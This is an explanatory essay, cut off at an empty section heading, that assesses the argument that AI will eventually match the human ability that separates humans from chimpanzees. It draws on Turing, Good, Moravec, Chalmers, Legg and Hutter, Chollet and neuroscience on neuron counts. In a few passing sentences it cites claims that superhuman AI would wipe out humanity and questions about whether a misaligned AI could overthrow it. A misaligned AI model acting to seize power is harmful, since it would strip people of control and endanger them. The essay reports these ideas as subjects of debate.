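# Arguments that AI will eventually match the human ability behind technological civilisation

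## The claim and the argument for it in outline

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived several million years ago, but only humans enrich uranium, put telescopes into orbit and live in cities of ten million people. Since the first electronic computers, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do what otherwise takes thought, will eventually produce machines with whatever ability explains this difference.

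Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated this expectation briefly in 2025. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI far beyond human ability would wipe out humanity, and they published answers to readers' questions alongside it. In one of these, *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, they predict that AI will at some point "probably fully achieve whatever it is that lets humans (and not chimpanzees)" make rockets, centrifuges and cities. They think a person can know this without a theory of intelligence, much as a pedestrian can see a truck coming without knowing how its engine works.

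The target ability is whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build a technological civilisation. AI reaches parity when it has all of this ability, whether or not the machines work as humans do.

### The wording

"At some point" sets no date, so the claim is weaker than an ordinary forecast. It is also harder to test, because it has no deadline to miss. A critic has to attack the reasons for it or show that something would permanently stop AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for both possibilities by saying "probably", but they don't give a probability.

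The word "fully" means that a machine with only most of the target ability would not satisfy the claim. Chess programs beat the best humans long ago, and the two authors, writing in the summer of 2025, granted that ChatGPT could do some mathematics, write code and compose poems. They still guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, reasoned less generally than a human child. There may also be no particular day on which everyone agrees that a machine has all of the target ability. They point out that nobody can say when computers started playing chess at a human level, but that it had already happened by the time programs were easily beating the world champion. They mostly avoid the phrases "human-level" and "artificial general intelligence", partly because people use them for several different milestones.

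The phrase "whatever it is" identifies the ability by what it produces. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another of the online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares treat "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but do not yet understand well, and they note that humans made fire before they knew the chemistry of combustion. They apply the label based on what a system can do, however it works inside, so an AI that did first-rate science would count even if it used methods no human would. The drawback is that nobody can confirm parity by opening up a machine and finding the right part, so the evidence has to come from what the machine produces.

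The argument compares humans with chimpanzees to separate out the abilities they share. Chimpanzees see, grasp, remember and live in groups about as humans do, so those abilities can't fully explain why humans can build rockets. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the thirty years before their book, while chimpanzees won none. They attribute the difference to human brains and how people use them. The claim is worded more loosely than this explanation. No single human could build a rocket from nothing, and some of the ability may lie in what groups accumulate and pass on.

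### Earlier versions

The idea is about as old as the programmable computer. Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He forecast that in about fifty years machines would play it so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He also hoped, without giving a date, that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This is close to the present claim, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive argument for it.

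Turing did suggest a method. He thought the program might need about a billion binary digits. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty people would take fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He preferred to write a simpler program, like a child's mind, and then teach it. Experimenters would try one "child machine" after another and keep the changes that helped, a procedure he compared to mutation and natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. He also remarked that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

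The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine within the twentieth century that far surpassed every intellectual activity of any human. No one did, but his guess that it would be a very large artificial neural net, learning from reward and punishment much as a child does, has held up better. Good gave mixed answers on whether the builders would have to understand what they were building. He wrote that designing the machine called for a better understanding of the brain or of thought, but also that a suitable network might learn the meanings of words for itself and so spare its makers a complete theory of meaning.

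In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Hans Moravec argued that vertebrates and molluscs evolved intelligence separately, which suggests that it is not so hard to construct. He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before any human managed it. He thought the field lacked computing power, and that engineers could close the gap with the brain, which he put at a factor of about a million, in a decade. The AI pioneer John McCarthy apparently wrote a reply later the same month, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), as his initials are on the file. It argued that there was no guarantee that the ideas then current would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec kept to his approach but moved the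 date, expecting cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stated the expectation as a premise: "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)." By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and by "before long", within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disaster, disinclination or active prevention. He offered two arguments, one from the possibility of emulation (simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves) and one from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He put the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but would have been surprised to see it within thirty years.

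Five years later Soares wrote MIRI's *Four Background Claims*. The first claim is that humans have a general ability to solve problems across very different domains. Under the second, he predicted that people would eventually develop human-equivalent machine intelligence, "likely within a century, barring catastrophe". His reasons were that brains are physical systems and that the human line took only a few million years to surpass the other apes in ability. He inferred from this short interval that engineers might need only fairly few key insights, and he thought people would come to understand intelligence and then program it. By 2025 his prediction was the same, but an important part of his reasoning had changed. In the online resources to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky respond to the worry that nobody understands intelligence by arguing that past progress in AI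 has not needed much understanding of it.

### What the claim leaves out

A prediction that AI will match humans can easily become a prediction that it will surpass them, as with Good's machine. Yudkowsky and Soares list "At some point, AI will surpass humans" as a separate item, directly below the claim about rockets and cities. Their definition of superhuman AI also has two parts. The machine must have the "spark of generality" that separates humans from chimpanzees, and it must be clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and finding out what is true. Only the first part concerns parity, and a machine could meet it without meeting the second. Chalmers notes that a perfect emulation of a brain would be only as clever as the brain, and that making the emulation more exact would not make it cleverer.

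The claim also does not require parity to come soon. MIRI's older page *Why AI Safety?* said that smarter-than-human AI might be 15 years away or 150. In *The Problem*, from 2025, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI took two decades. Someone could have accepted the long-run claim when each page was published and still think the 2025 estimate is far too short.

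The argument does not claim that machines will become conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Not necessarily" to the question *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, and the book does not discuss the matter. Soares had given the reason in 2015. Even if humans have some inner feature that no computer could copy, such as subjective experience, this would affect the argument only if machines could not solve problems without it. Chalmers also sets consciousness aside, by stipulating that intelligence is measured wholly by behaviour.

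The book's case that AI is dangerous rests on further claims about what goals AI systems would have and whether humans could stop them. A Lawfare review calls the book's central thesis unproven because of three open questions: how hard it is to align AI (to make it pursue what its makers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Someone could leave all three open and still expect AI to match the human ability behind technological civilisation. The catastrophe Yudkowsky and Soares describe, however, requires machines with at least that ability.

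### The argument

Taken together, these authors supply the parts of a single argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. There is a real ability that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and it is what lets humans build a technological civilisation.
2. It is the work of a physical system, and machines can do the same work.
3. People can find a machine that does this work without first understanding how the ability works.
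4. The effort to find one will go on long enough to succeed.

So AI will, at some point, have all of the target ability.

A weak form of Premise 1 is easy to accept, because humans have built rockets. The premise becomes contentious when it refers to general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many domains, including ones the learner's ancestors never met. Soares says the economist Robin Hanson defends versions of the opposite view, that humans have a collection of special-purpose abilities and no general one for a machine to acquire.

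For premise 2, the human brain serves as an existence proof, an actual case showing that matter can have the ability. It takes more argument to show that silicon can have it too.

Premise 3 draws on two processes, natural selection and the training of neural networks, and both need some explanation.

Natural selection is a blind search, a process that finds working designs by variation and selection without anyone comparing or understanding them. Organisms pass their genes to their offspring with occasional errors. Most errors do harm or make no difference, but a few leave their bearers with slightly more surviving young. Over many generations those versions spread through the population, and later errors can build on them. Moravec explained that this search gets much further than pure guessing because it goes in stages. For a device with forty parts and two options for each part, trying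 every combination takes 2^40 trials, about a trillion. A search that settles five parts at a time, and keeps each good group before starting on the next, needs at most 8 × 32 = 256. This works only if each group is useful before the rest is in place, and Moravec warned that the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design.

An artificial neural network is a very large arithmetic formula, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. It then passes its output to other units. A language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A network's abilities depend mostly on its weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B,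 which Yudkowsky and Soares describe in *A Full Description of an LLM*, has about 405 billion of them.

A training program sets these numbers, rather than an engineer. It starts with random weights and runs the network on examples that come with their answers. For a language model, the examples are passages of text and the answer is the word that actually follows. The passages amount to roughly all the text on the internet, according to a University of Illinois course page. The program measures the error, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce it, and moves each weight a little that way. This is called gradient descent. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. At w = 1 the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error there is −16, so w should go up. Raising w by 0.05 times the size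 of the slope brings it to 1.8, where the error is 5.76. The next step brings it to 2.28, where the error is about 2.07, and further steps bring it closer to 3. A San Diego State University outreach page compares the procedure to hiking downhill in thick fog, where the walker can feel only the slope underfoot.

The code that does this adjusting is ordinary and readable, but the resulting network is not. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against confusing the two, because experts know a lot about how to grow an AI but very little about how the grown AI works. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed the method, said in a television interview that designing the learning algorithm was a bit like designing the principle of evolution. But mutations are random, whereas gradient descent computes a useful direction for every weight at every step, and MIRI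 accordingly describes deep learning as much less random than natural selection. Both processes matter for premise 3. Evolution found the target ability itself by searching without understanding, and engineers who use gradient descent run such a search on purpose and get abilities that nobody designed. It is an inference that gradient descent can also reach the target ability, and it depends on how much searching is needed, since almost any search would succeed with unlimited trials.

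This links premise 3 to premise 4, because a more demanding search takes longer, which leaves more time for a defeater to occur. Soares's "barring catastrophe" and Chalmers's "absent defeaters" exclude that possibility from their claims. Yudkowsky and Soares's sentence has no such clause, so its "probably" has to account for the chance of a disaster or a permanent ban.

Someone who gave each of the four premises a 90 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all four together only about 66 per cent. This figure somewhat understates the chance that the conclusion is true, because it could be true even if premise 3 is false. People might work out how intelligence operates and build it by design, as Soares expected in 2015. The conclusion does depend on premise 2, because if machines cannot do the work at all, no amount of searching or understanding will produce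 one that does.

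## Whether there is one general ability to match

Premise 1 leaves open whether the target ability is one general ability or a large collection of separate ones. If it is general, engineers who find a single method for it would get reactor design and molecular biology together, but if they have to copy hundreds of special skills, they may copy most of them and still fall short of the target ability.

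### The versatility argument

In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another of their online answers, Yudkowsky and Soares credit the versatility of human minds for feats that humans did not evolve to perform and have no special instinct for. They give the example of the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface of the sea. Neither animal could survive in the other's place, but humans have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale in machines they built.

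According to this argument, natural selection can make a skill inborn only if the skill helped ancestors survive and reproduce. Early humans chipped handaxes and rarely faced harder engineering than making a spear. A talent for rocketry would not have helped them have more children, so no human is born knowing how to build a rocket. Yet people with brains much like theirs now design rockets and nuclear reactors, so they must have learned how, using capacities that evolved for something else.

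*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, an essay on why advanced AI might kill everyone, uses this observation to define general intelligence as whatever lets human brains do astrophysics, even though natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at it. The essay also distinguishes the mental machinery for science from knowledge of a science. Many clever people can't solve physics problems because they never studied physics, and an AI could likewise have the machinery without the knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares also judge generality by how much a mind can learn rather than by what it already knows.

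Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate two ways of learning with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises a separate series of turns for each place she goes, such as the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she knows, but if both have to drive somewhere new without directions, only Beth can work out the way. Beth can also find a route that avoids the rush hour, or lay out the streets of another town. Mice can learn a maze, so the ability to learn does not by itself set humans apart. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that more of human learning resembles Beth's, with pieces that people can reuse in unfamiliar situations. They say they don't know how the brain does this.

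The versatility argument rules out an inborn skill at reactor design, but it doesn't prove that the ability to learn is a single thing. Language, imitation and a feel for cause and effect could have evolved for separate reasons and together made reactors possible, and knowledge left by earlier generations may also have contributed. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (François Chollet, 2019) compares the mind to the body. Human bodies evolved, roughly speaking, for running on the East African savanna, yet people climb Everest, swim across lakes and play basketball. If researchers gave many people a range of athletic tests, the results would correlate, and statistical analysis would show a general factor of "fitness". Even the fittest person, though, could not survive on Venus. Chollet thinks the mind is also general only within limits, able to handle far more than the problems that shaped it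 but still specialised.

Psychologists find a similar statistical factor in intelligence tests and call it *g*. It describes how humans differ from one another, whereas the ability behind technological civilisation is one that nearly all humans share and chimpanzees lack. People could therefore settle whether *g* is real and still know little about whether that ability is a single, general one.

### Attempts at a definition

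Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. They consider one mind more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments, faced with a wider range of complicated challenges. They admit that this is not a formal definition, because they have no way of counting environments or challenges.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed a formal one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, and turn it into a formula:

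Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability to each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent might receive next.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
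- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments have a small K.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight. A 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit description gives 1/1,048,576. A poor result of 0.1 in the simpler environment therefore adds over a hundred times as much to an agent's score as an excellent 0.9 in the more complicated one.

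Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone would expect 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

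The formula does capture something about generality. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low because it does well in one fairly complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a much cruder program, which keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and nine times out of ten takes the action with the best record.

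That crude program could not design a rocket either. The formula differs from the human ability here because it covers every computable environment, nearly all of them unlike anything people meet, and gives engineering no special weight. Legg and Hutter describe the human brain as "quite specialised", because much of it processes signals from human sense organs, and they were unsure whether people would outscore some machine-learning algorithms by much, or at all. Outscoring humans on this measure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to build a city. Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also change with the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length.

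Chollet starts from human tasks instead. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over a stated range of tasks, taking into account the system's built-in knowledge, the amount of experience it had and how hard it was to get from that experience to the tasks. If two beginners with the same background reach the same standard at chess, one after fifty games and the other after five thousand, the quicker learner is more intelligent on this definition. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it to any level by building in knowledge or adding training data.

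Chollet also grades systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game does not generalise at all, because it never faces a situation it wasn't built to cover. An image classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs generalises locally. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would generalise broadly. The highest grade is for handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he knew of no example outside biology. The strictest version of his test requires the situation to be new to the system's developer as well. Humans pass it if evolution counts as their developer, because they now handle situations that none of their ancestors met, which is the versatility argument in more technical language.

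Chollet's definition fits the target ability better than Legg and Hutter's because he limits the range of tasks to human experience. But he also defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, which is not part of the claim about rockets. A machine that needed ten thousand times as much practice as a human engineer to build a working reactor would count towards parity, yet Chollet would rate its intelligence low. He put his definition into practice with a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

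### Four hard cases

Deep Blue is the easiest of the four. It couldn't even play draughts. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Deep Blue won without the whole range of human reasoning, which many people in the 1970s had thought chess required. Chollet explains why they were wrong. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning and could have learned other things. Deep Blue's engineers put the skill in directly, so its victories are evidence of their intelligence rather than its own.

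AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, is harder to classify as narrow or general. A variant of its algorithm later broke records in chess and also did very well at Atari video games. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a real gain in generality, though none of these programs could go to the shop and buy milk. Chollet was less impressed in 2019, since he knew of no use for AlphaGo or its successor AlphaZero outside board games. The disagreement comes partly from treating a training method and the networks it produces as the same thing. The method worked for several games, but each trained network played only the game it had practised. A general method might be enough to match human ability if something also noticed each new problem, set up the practice and decided what counted as success, all of which people did for AlphaGo and its successors.

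A lookup table is a difficult case for the opposite reason, because it can behave well without learning much. Chollet describes a program that stores the situations it has met, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, although it barely generalises. A table large enough to contain the right response to every possible history of observations would behave like a brilliant engineer. Chalmers would have to call it intelligent, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. It would also count as intelligent under Legg and Hutter's formula, which places no limits on an agent's inner workings, but Chollet would credit whoever filled in the table.

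If parity depends on what a system produces, the giant table passes, but nobody could build it. A table with one entry for every possible sequence of 100 yes-or-no observations would need 2^100 entries, or about 10^30, and an engineer takes in far more than 100 bits in a morning. Any machine small enough to exist therefore has to generalise, because it must respond well to situations that nobody stored in it.

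The most realistic case is a team of narrow programs. One predicts the shapes of proteins, one designs turbines, one drafts contracts, and a dispatcher sends each job to the right program. Such a team might do everything that human professionals did last year, but fail at a new kind of problem that none of its programs can handle. If human researchers build the missing program, they supply part of the ability that the AI was meant to match. If the team can build it unaided, then it can learn new domains, and it is general in the sense that matters for building rockets, even though no single program is.

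### The case for special-purpose minds

Many evolutionary psychologists think much of the mind consists of modules, special-purpose mechanisms that each evolved to solve a particular problem. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky held a similar view, and Soares has attributed versions of it to Robin Hanson. As Soares described the position, computers will keep beating humans at one narrow task after another without ever acquiring generality.

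The versatility argument is the standard reply, since nobody has a mental module for reactors. A defender of modules can answer that people put old modules to new uses. Chollet reports some evidence that fits this. People quickly find a nearly optimal shortest route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms. They are very good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, much worse in three and helpless in four. Human problem-solving evidently relies on the mental abilities people use to see and get around.

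Even so, something has to choose among the modules, combine them and check the result, in fields that did not exist when the modules evolved. Whether to call this a "general ability" is partly a matter of taste. Chollet thinks the mind is probably neither a collection of special-purpose programs nor a blank slate.

A different doubt comes from *general intelligence is not that definite*, one of a series of online notes about thinking. Its author sees thinking as a collection of methods that people keep adding to, including languages, mathematical concepts, writing and the scientific method, so any line between minds that have general intelligence and minds that lack it would be arbitrary. The author argues that formulas for ideal agents don't help, because calling a real mind an approximation of one is like calling a theorem an approximate formula for the whole of mathematics. The author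 concedes that there is "a unity to being good at things" and that this picture of thinking has trouble explaining it. The claim about rockets also doesn't need a principled line between kinds of mind, because it compares machines only with what humans have already done.

### The dispute over whether humans are general

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, had called it "complete BS" on a podcast, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

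In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors argued against calling humans general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They consider two reasons for using the term. The first is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things, to which they answer that hardly any such adult can play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humans can specialise in whatever they choose. Their counterexample is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, who plays far worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. They say people call him good at chess because they compare him with other people. They conclude that humans adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to address, and feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

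Yudkowsky and Soares had already granted the point about chess. They say human intelligence is not universal and claim only that it is immensely more general than Deep Blue's. Their real disagreement with Goldfeder and colleagues is over the range of tasks that humans evolved to address. Rocketry and reactor physics lie outside that range on any ordinary reading, yet humans learned them. Goldfeder and colleagues could stretch the range to include everything that draws on evolved skills, but it would then include all of technology and no longer limit anything.

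Their proposal would more than satisfy the claim about rockets. They want the field to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and learn useful tasks that humans can't. Such a system would have the whole target ability. They expect it to need a variety of specialised models, and doubt that one program will ever be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry. This is a disagreement about how to build such a system, and it doesn't rule out building one.

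Hassabis's argument also has a weakness. He says the brain is general in the sense of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Given enough time, memory and data, a brain could then learn anything computable. By that standard a programmable calculator with unlimited memory would be general too, and it can't build rockets. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. The arithmetic supports them. A rule that gives a yes or a no for every combination of a hundred yes-or-no inputs usually takes about 2^100 bits to write down, far more than any brain could hold. No computer could hold that much either, so this limit gives no reason to expect machines to fall short of humans. The human ability is much wider than chess and much narrower than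 everything computable, and we learn little from either argument about abilities in that range.

### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to these theorems, any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

For example, three boxes might each hold either a prize or nothing, with all eight arrangements equally likely. A searcher opens boxes until it finds a prize. In four of the eight arrangements it succeeds with the first box, in two it needs a second box, in one it needs all three, and in one there is no prize to find. These numbers are the same whatever order it opens the boxes in. But if the prize is usually in the left-hand box, a searcher that starts there will do better than one that starts elsewhere. Any advantage one method has over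 another comes from how well it suits the kind of problem it is used on.

Goldfeder and colleagues infer that no machine could be good at everything. This seems right, but the claim about rockets doesn't require a machine that is. Chollet points out that the theorems give equal weight to every possible problem, while the problems that matter in practice come from a universe with particular laws. Most of the problems the theorems average over have no pattern to find. Legg and Hutter also weight problems unequally, which is why one agent can score higher than another on their formula. The theorems apply to brains as much as to computers, and humans have still learned both metallurgy and genetics.

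The paper's second argument is separate from its theorems. It says that a learner with finite energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, so a specialist should outperform a generalist. This assumes that the tasks compete with each other. The paper acknowledges that training on several tasks at once can help when the tasks share structure and hurt when they don't. How much structure physics, engineering and management share is an empirical question. Humans surpassed chimpanzees in all three without evolving for any of them, which suggests that the overlap is considerable.

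### If the phrase names nothing single

Even if the critics are right that no single property deserves the name "general intelligence", the prediction would still be meaningful, because Yudkowsky and Soares identify the ability by what it has produced, such as rockets, centrifuges and cities. But the argument for the prediction would need new terms, and Chalmers has supplied some.

Chalmers defends the stronger conclusion that machines will design better machines, which will design better ones still, until they far surpass humans. In place of intelligence, he uses two specific capacities, G and H. An increase in G must bring at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is some capacity that people care about, and a large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H. G might be programming ability, and H might be a particular kind of reasoning. If people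 can make a machine with more G than they have, a series of machines with increasing G should follow unless something prevents it, and H should rise along with G.

The same change of vocabulary works for arguments about parity. Someone could list the capacities that a technological civilisation requires, such as finding out how a new material behaves, designing an engine or getting ten thousand people to work to one plan, and then ask whether machines could match humans at each. This doesn't require a common scale of intelligence. It also works if Hanson is right about modules, because engineers could in principle match a finite set of modules one at a time. Nor does it require self-amplification, since machines might reach the human level with people doing all the designing.

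The correlation between G and H is harder to carry over to artificial systems. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers warns that this may not be true of such systems, and treats the extent of the correlation as an open question. He offers two points that reduce the problem. The correlation has to hold only within some type of system that people can create. G may also rise with the ability to create systems that have H, even if it doesn't rise with H itself. For example, an excellent programmer with no gift for chemistry might still write a program that is good at chemistry. In the team of narrow programs, this programmer's role would be to build new members.

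Chalmers can also rely on G growing far past the human level, which an argument for parity does not assume. Without that growth, anyone who gives up the single ability has to make a separate case for every capacity on the list. A single missing capacity would then mean that AI had not "fully" matched the human ability. Progress in mathematics would also be weaker evidence that machines will learn to run a factory.

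## Whether brains or culture set humans apart from apes

Researchers disagree about where humans got the ability to build a technological civilisation. Some credit the individual brain, which they think learns and reasons far better than a chimpanzee's. Others credit cumulative culture, the knowledge that grows over generations beyond what one person could invent. The answer affects what engineers have to build, which might be only a better learner or might be something that does the work of a whole society.

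### A small change in a short time

In his 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares answered people who think general intelligence runs on algorithms so complicated that programmers will need many centuries to write them. By his figure, the genus *Homo* split from its nearest relatives 2.8 million years ago, or 112,000 generations at 25 years each. Natural selection seldom builds complicated new organs so quickly. Soares inferred that evolution can't have added anything very complicated, and that chimpanzees (strictly, the ancestor they share with humans) already had the building blocks of general intelligence. He therefore expected that engineers would need few key insights.

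This inference has a gap, because the short time limits how much selection could add to the genes, not how much an engineer would have to understand. A mutation that keeps the brain growing for a few extra months is a small change, but it helps only an animal that already has a brain worth enlarging. The argument also assumes that genes made most of the difference. If culture accounts for much of the difference, the speed is less surprising, because one person can teach another a discovery in an afternoon.

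### A large primate brain

Neuroscientists can check whether the change to the brain was small. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reviewed the evidence in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013). Her laboratory developed a way to count brain cells by turning the tissue into a liquid in which their nuclei float freely. The average human brain turned out to have about 86 billion neurons, the number expected for a primate brain of that size.

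Adding neurons enlarges a primate brain less than a rodent brain. A tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 35 times as large, but a primate brain only ten or eleven times as large. A rodent with a human-sized brain of 1.5 kilograms would have only about 12 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel predicted 28 billion for the chimpanzee and 33 billion for the gorilla, so humans have roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee, divided among the parts of the brain in much the same proportions. From the size of fossil skulls, she and a colleague estimated 27 to 35 billion for *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*.

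The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the range of estimates at 61 to 99 billion, though even the lowest estimate is more than twice the number predicted for chimpanzees. Other work also suggests that the evolutionary change was modest. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution*, *Homo* got its large brain mainly by extending the fast growth of the foetal brain into early infancy, and changes in the activity of a few regulators were enough to do this. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* points out that other primates have counterparts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions that humans use for language.

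The simplest version of the theory, that humans are clever because they have the most neurons, did not last long. In 2013 Herculano-Houzel expected humans to have more neurons than any other animal. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) then reported 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human average. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, and the team thought this might be related to specialised senses and movements. Researchers then turned to the cerebral cortex, where humans do have the most neurons. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons for humans and 6 to 11 billion for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants.

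This lead is much smaller than the difference in what the species have built. Human adults also differ in their number of cortical neurons by 100 per cent or more, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and people at the low end presumably still learn to talk and hold down jobs. How the neurons are organised probably matters too. In rhesus monkeys, working memory seems to occupy most of the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In humans it has moved to the back of that region, and *The prefrontal cortex* links the space this left, and a much enlarged area at the very front, to more abstract thought. So the human brain isn't purely a scaled-up monkey brain, though nobody has found a wholly new organ in it.

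### How more capacity could produce new abilities

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, try to explain how a threefold increase in neurons could be enough to make algebra possible. They think a genetic increase in information capacity accounts for most of what is unique in human thought. By information capacity they mean the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They reject "silver bullet" theories, each of which credits a single special adaptation, such as grammar or the ability to work out what others are thinking.

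Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence includes tasks that have nothing to do with language or social life. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get this right nine times in ten, and monkeys took 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children between three and five needed about 203 trials, and six-year-olds about 96. In experiments on how long a memory lasts, pigeons forgot about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys about three times as fast as humans. They argue that an adaptation for grammar or social life would not explain differences like these.

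A difference of degree in memory can become a difference of kind in ability. A learner that can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB sees ABA or BAB, so it can't notice that AB repeats. A learner that can hold four can notice this and then apply the rule to longer sequences. Analogies also need at least four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar". Computer science has a similar result. If a machine's working memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed memory could handle. It can check that a string consists of AB repeated, but not that a run of As is followed by an equally long run of Bs, because that requires keeping count.

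Cantlon and Piantadosi compare this with the history of AI. In speech recognition, chess and computer vision, experts once expected to succeed by building knowledge of each subject into their programs, but simpler methods with more computing power did better. Some abilities also appeared only in networks with billions of adjustable numbers. If evolution turned apes into humans chiefly by adding capacity, engineers with an ape-like learner could hope to reach human ability by making it bigger.

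They acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly and that researchers still have to test whether it causes the differences between humans and apes. Some results also complicate this explanation. For example, after a year of practice, chimpanzees that saw five numerals flash on a screen for less than a second remembered their positions about as well as people did. The analogy with neural networks is suggestive, but a network that improves with size doesn't necessarily lack the same things as a chimpanzee.

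### The steps before the last one

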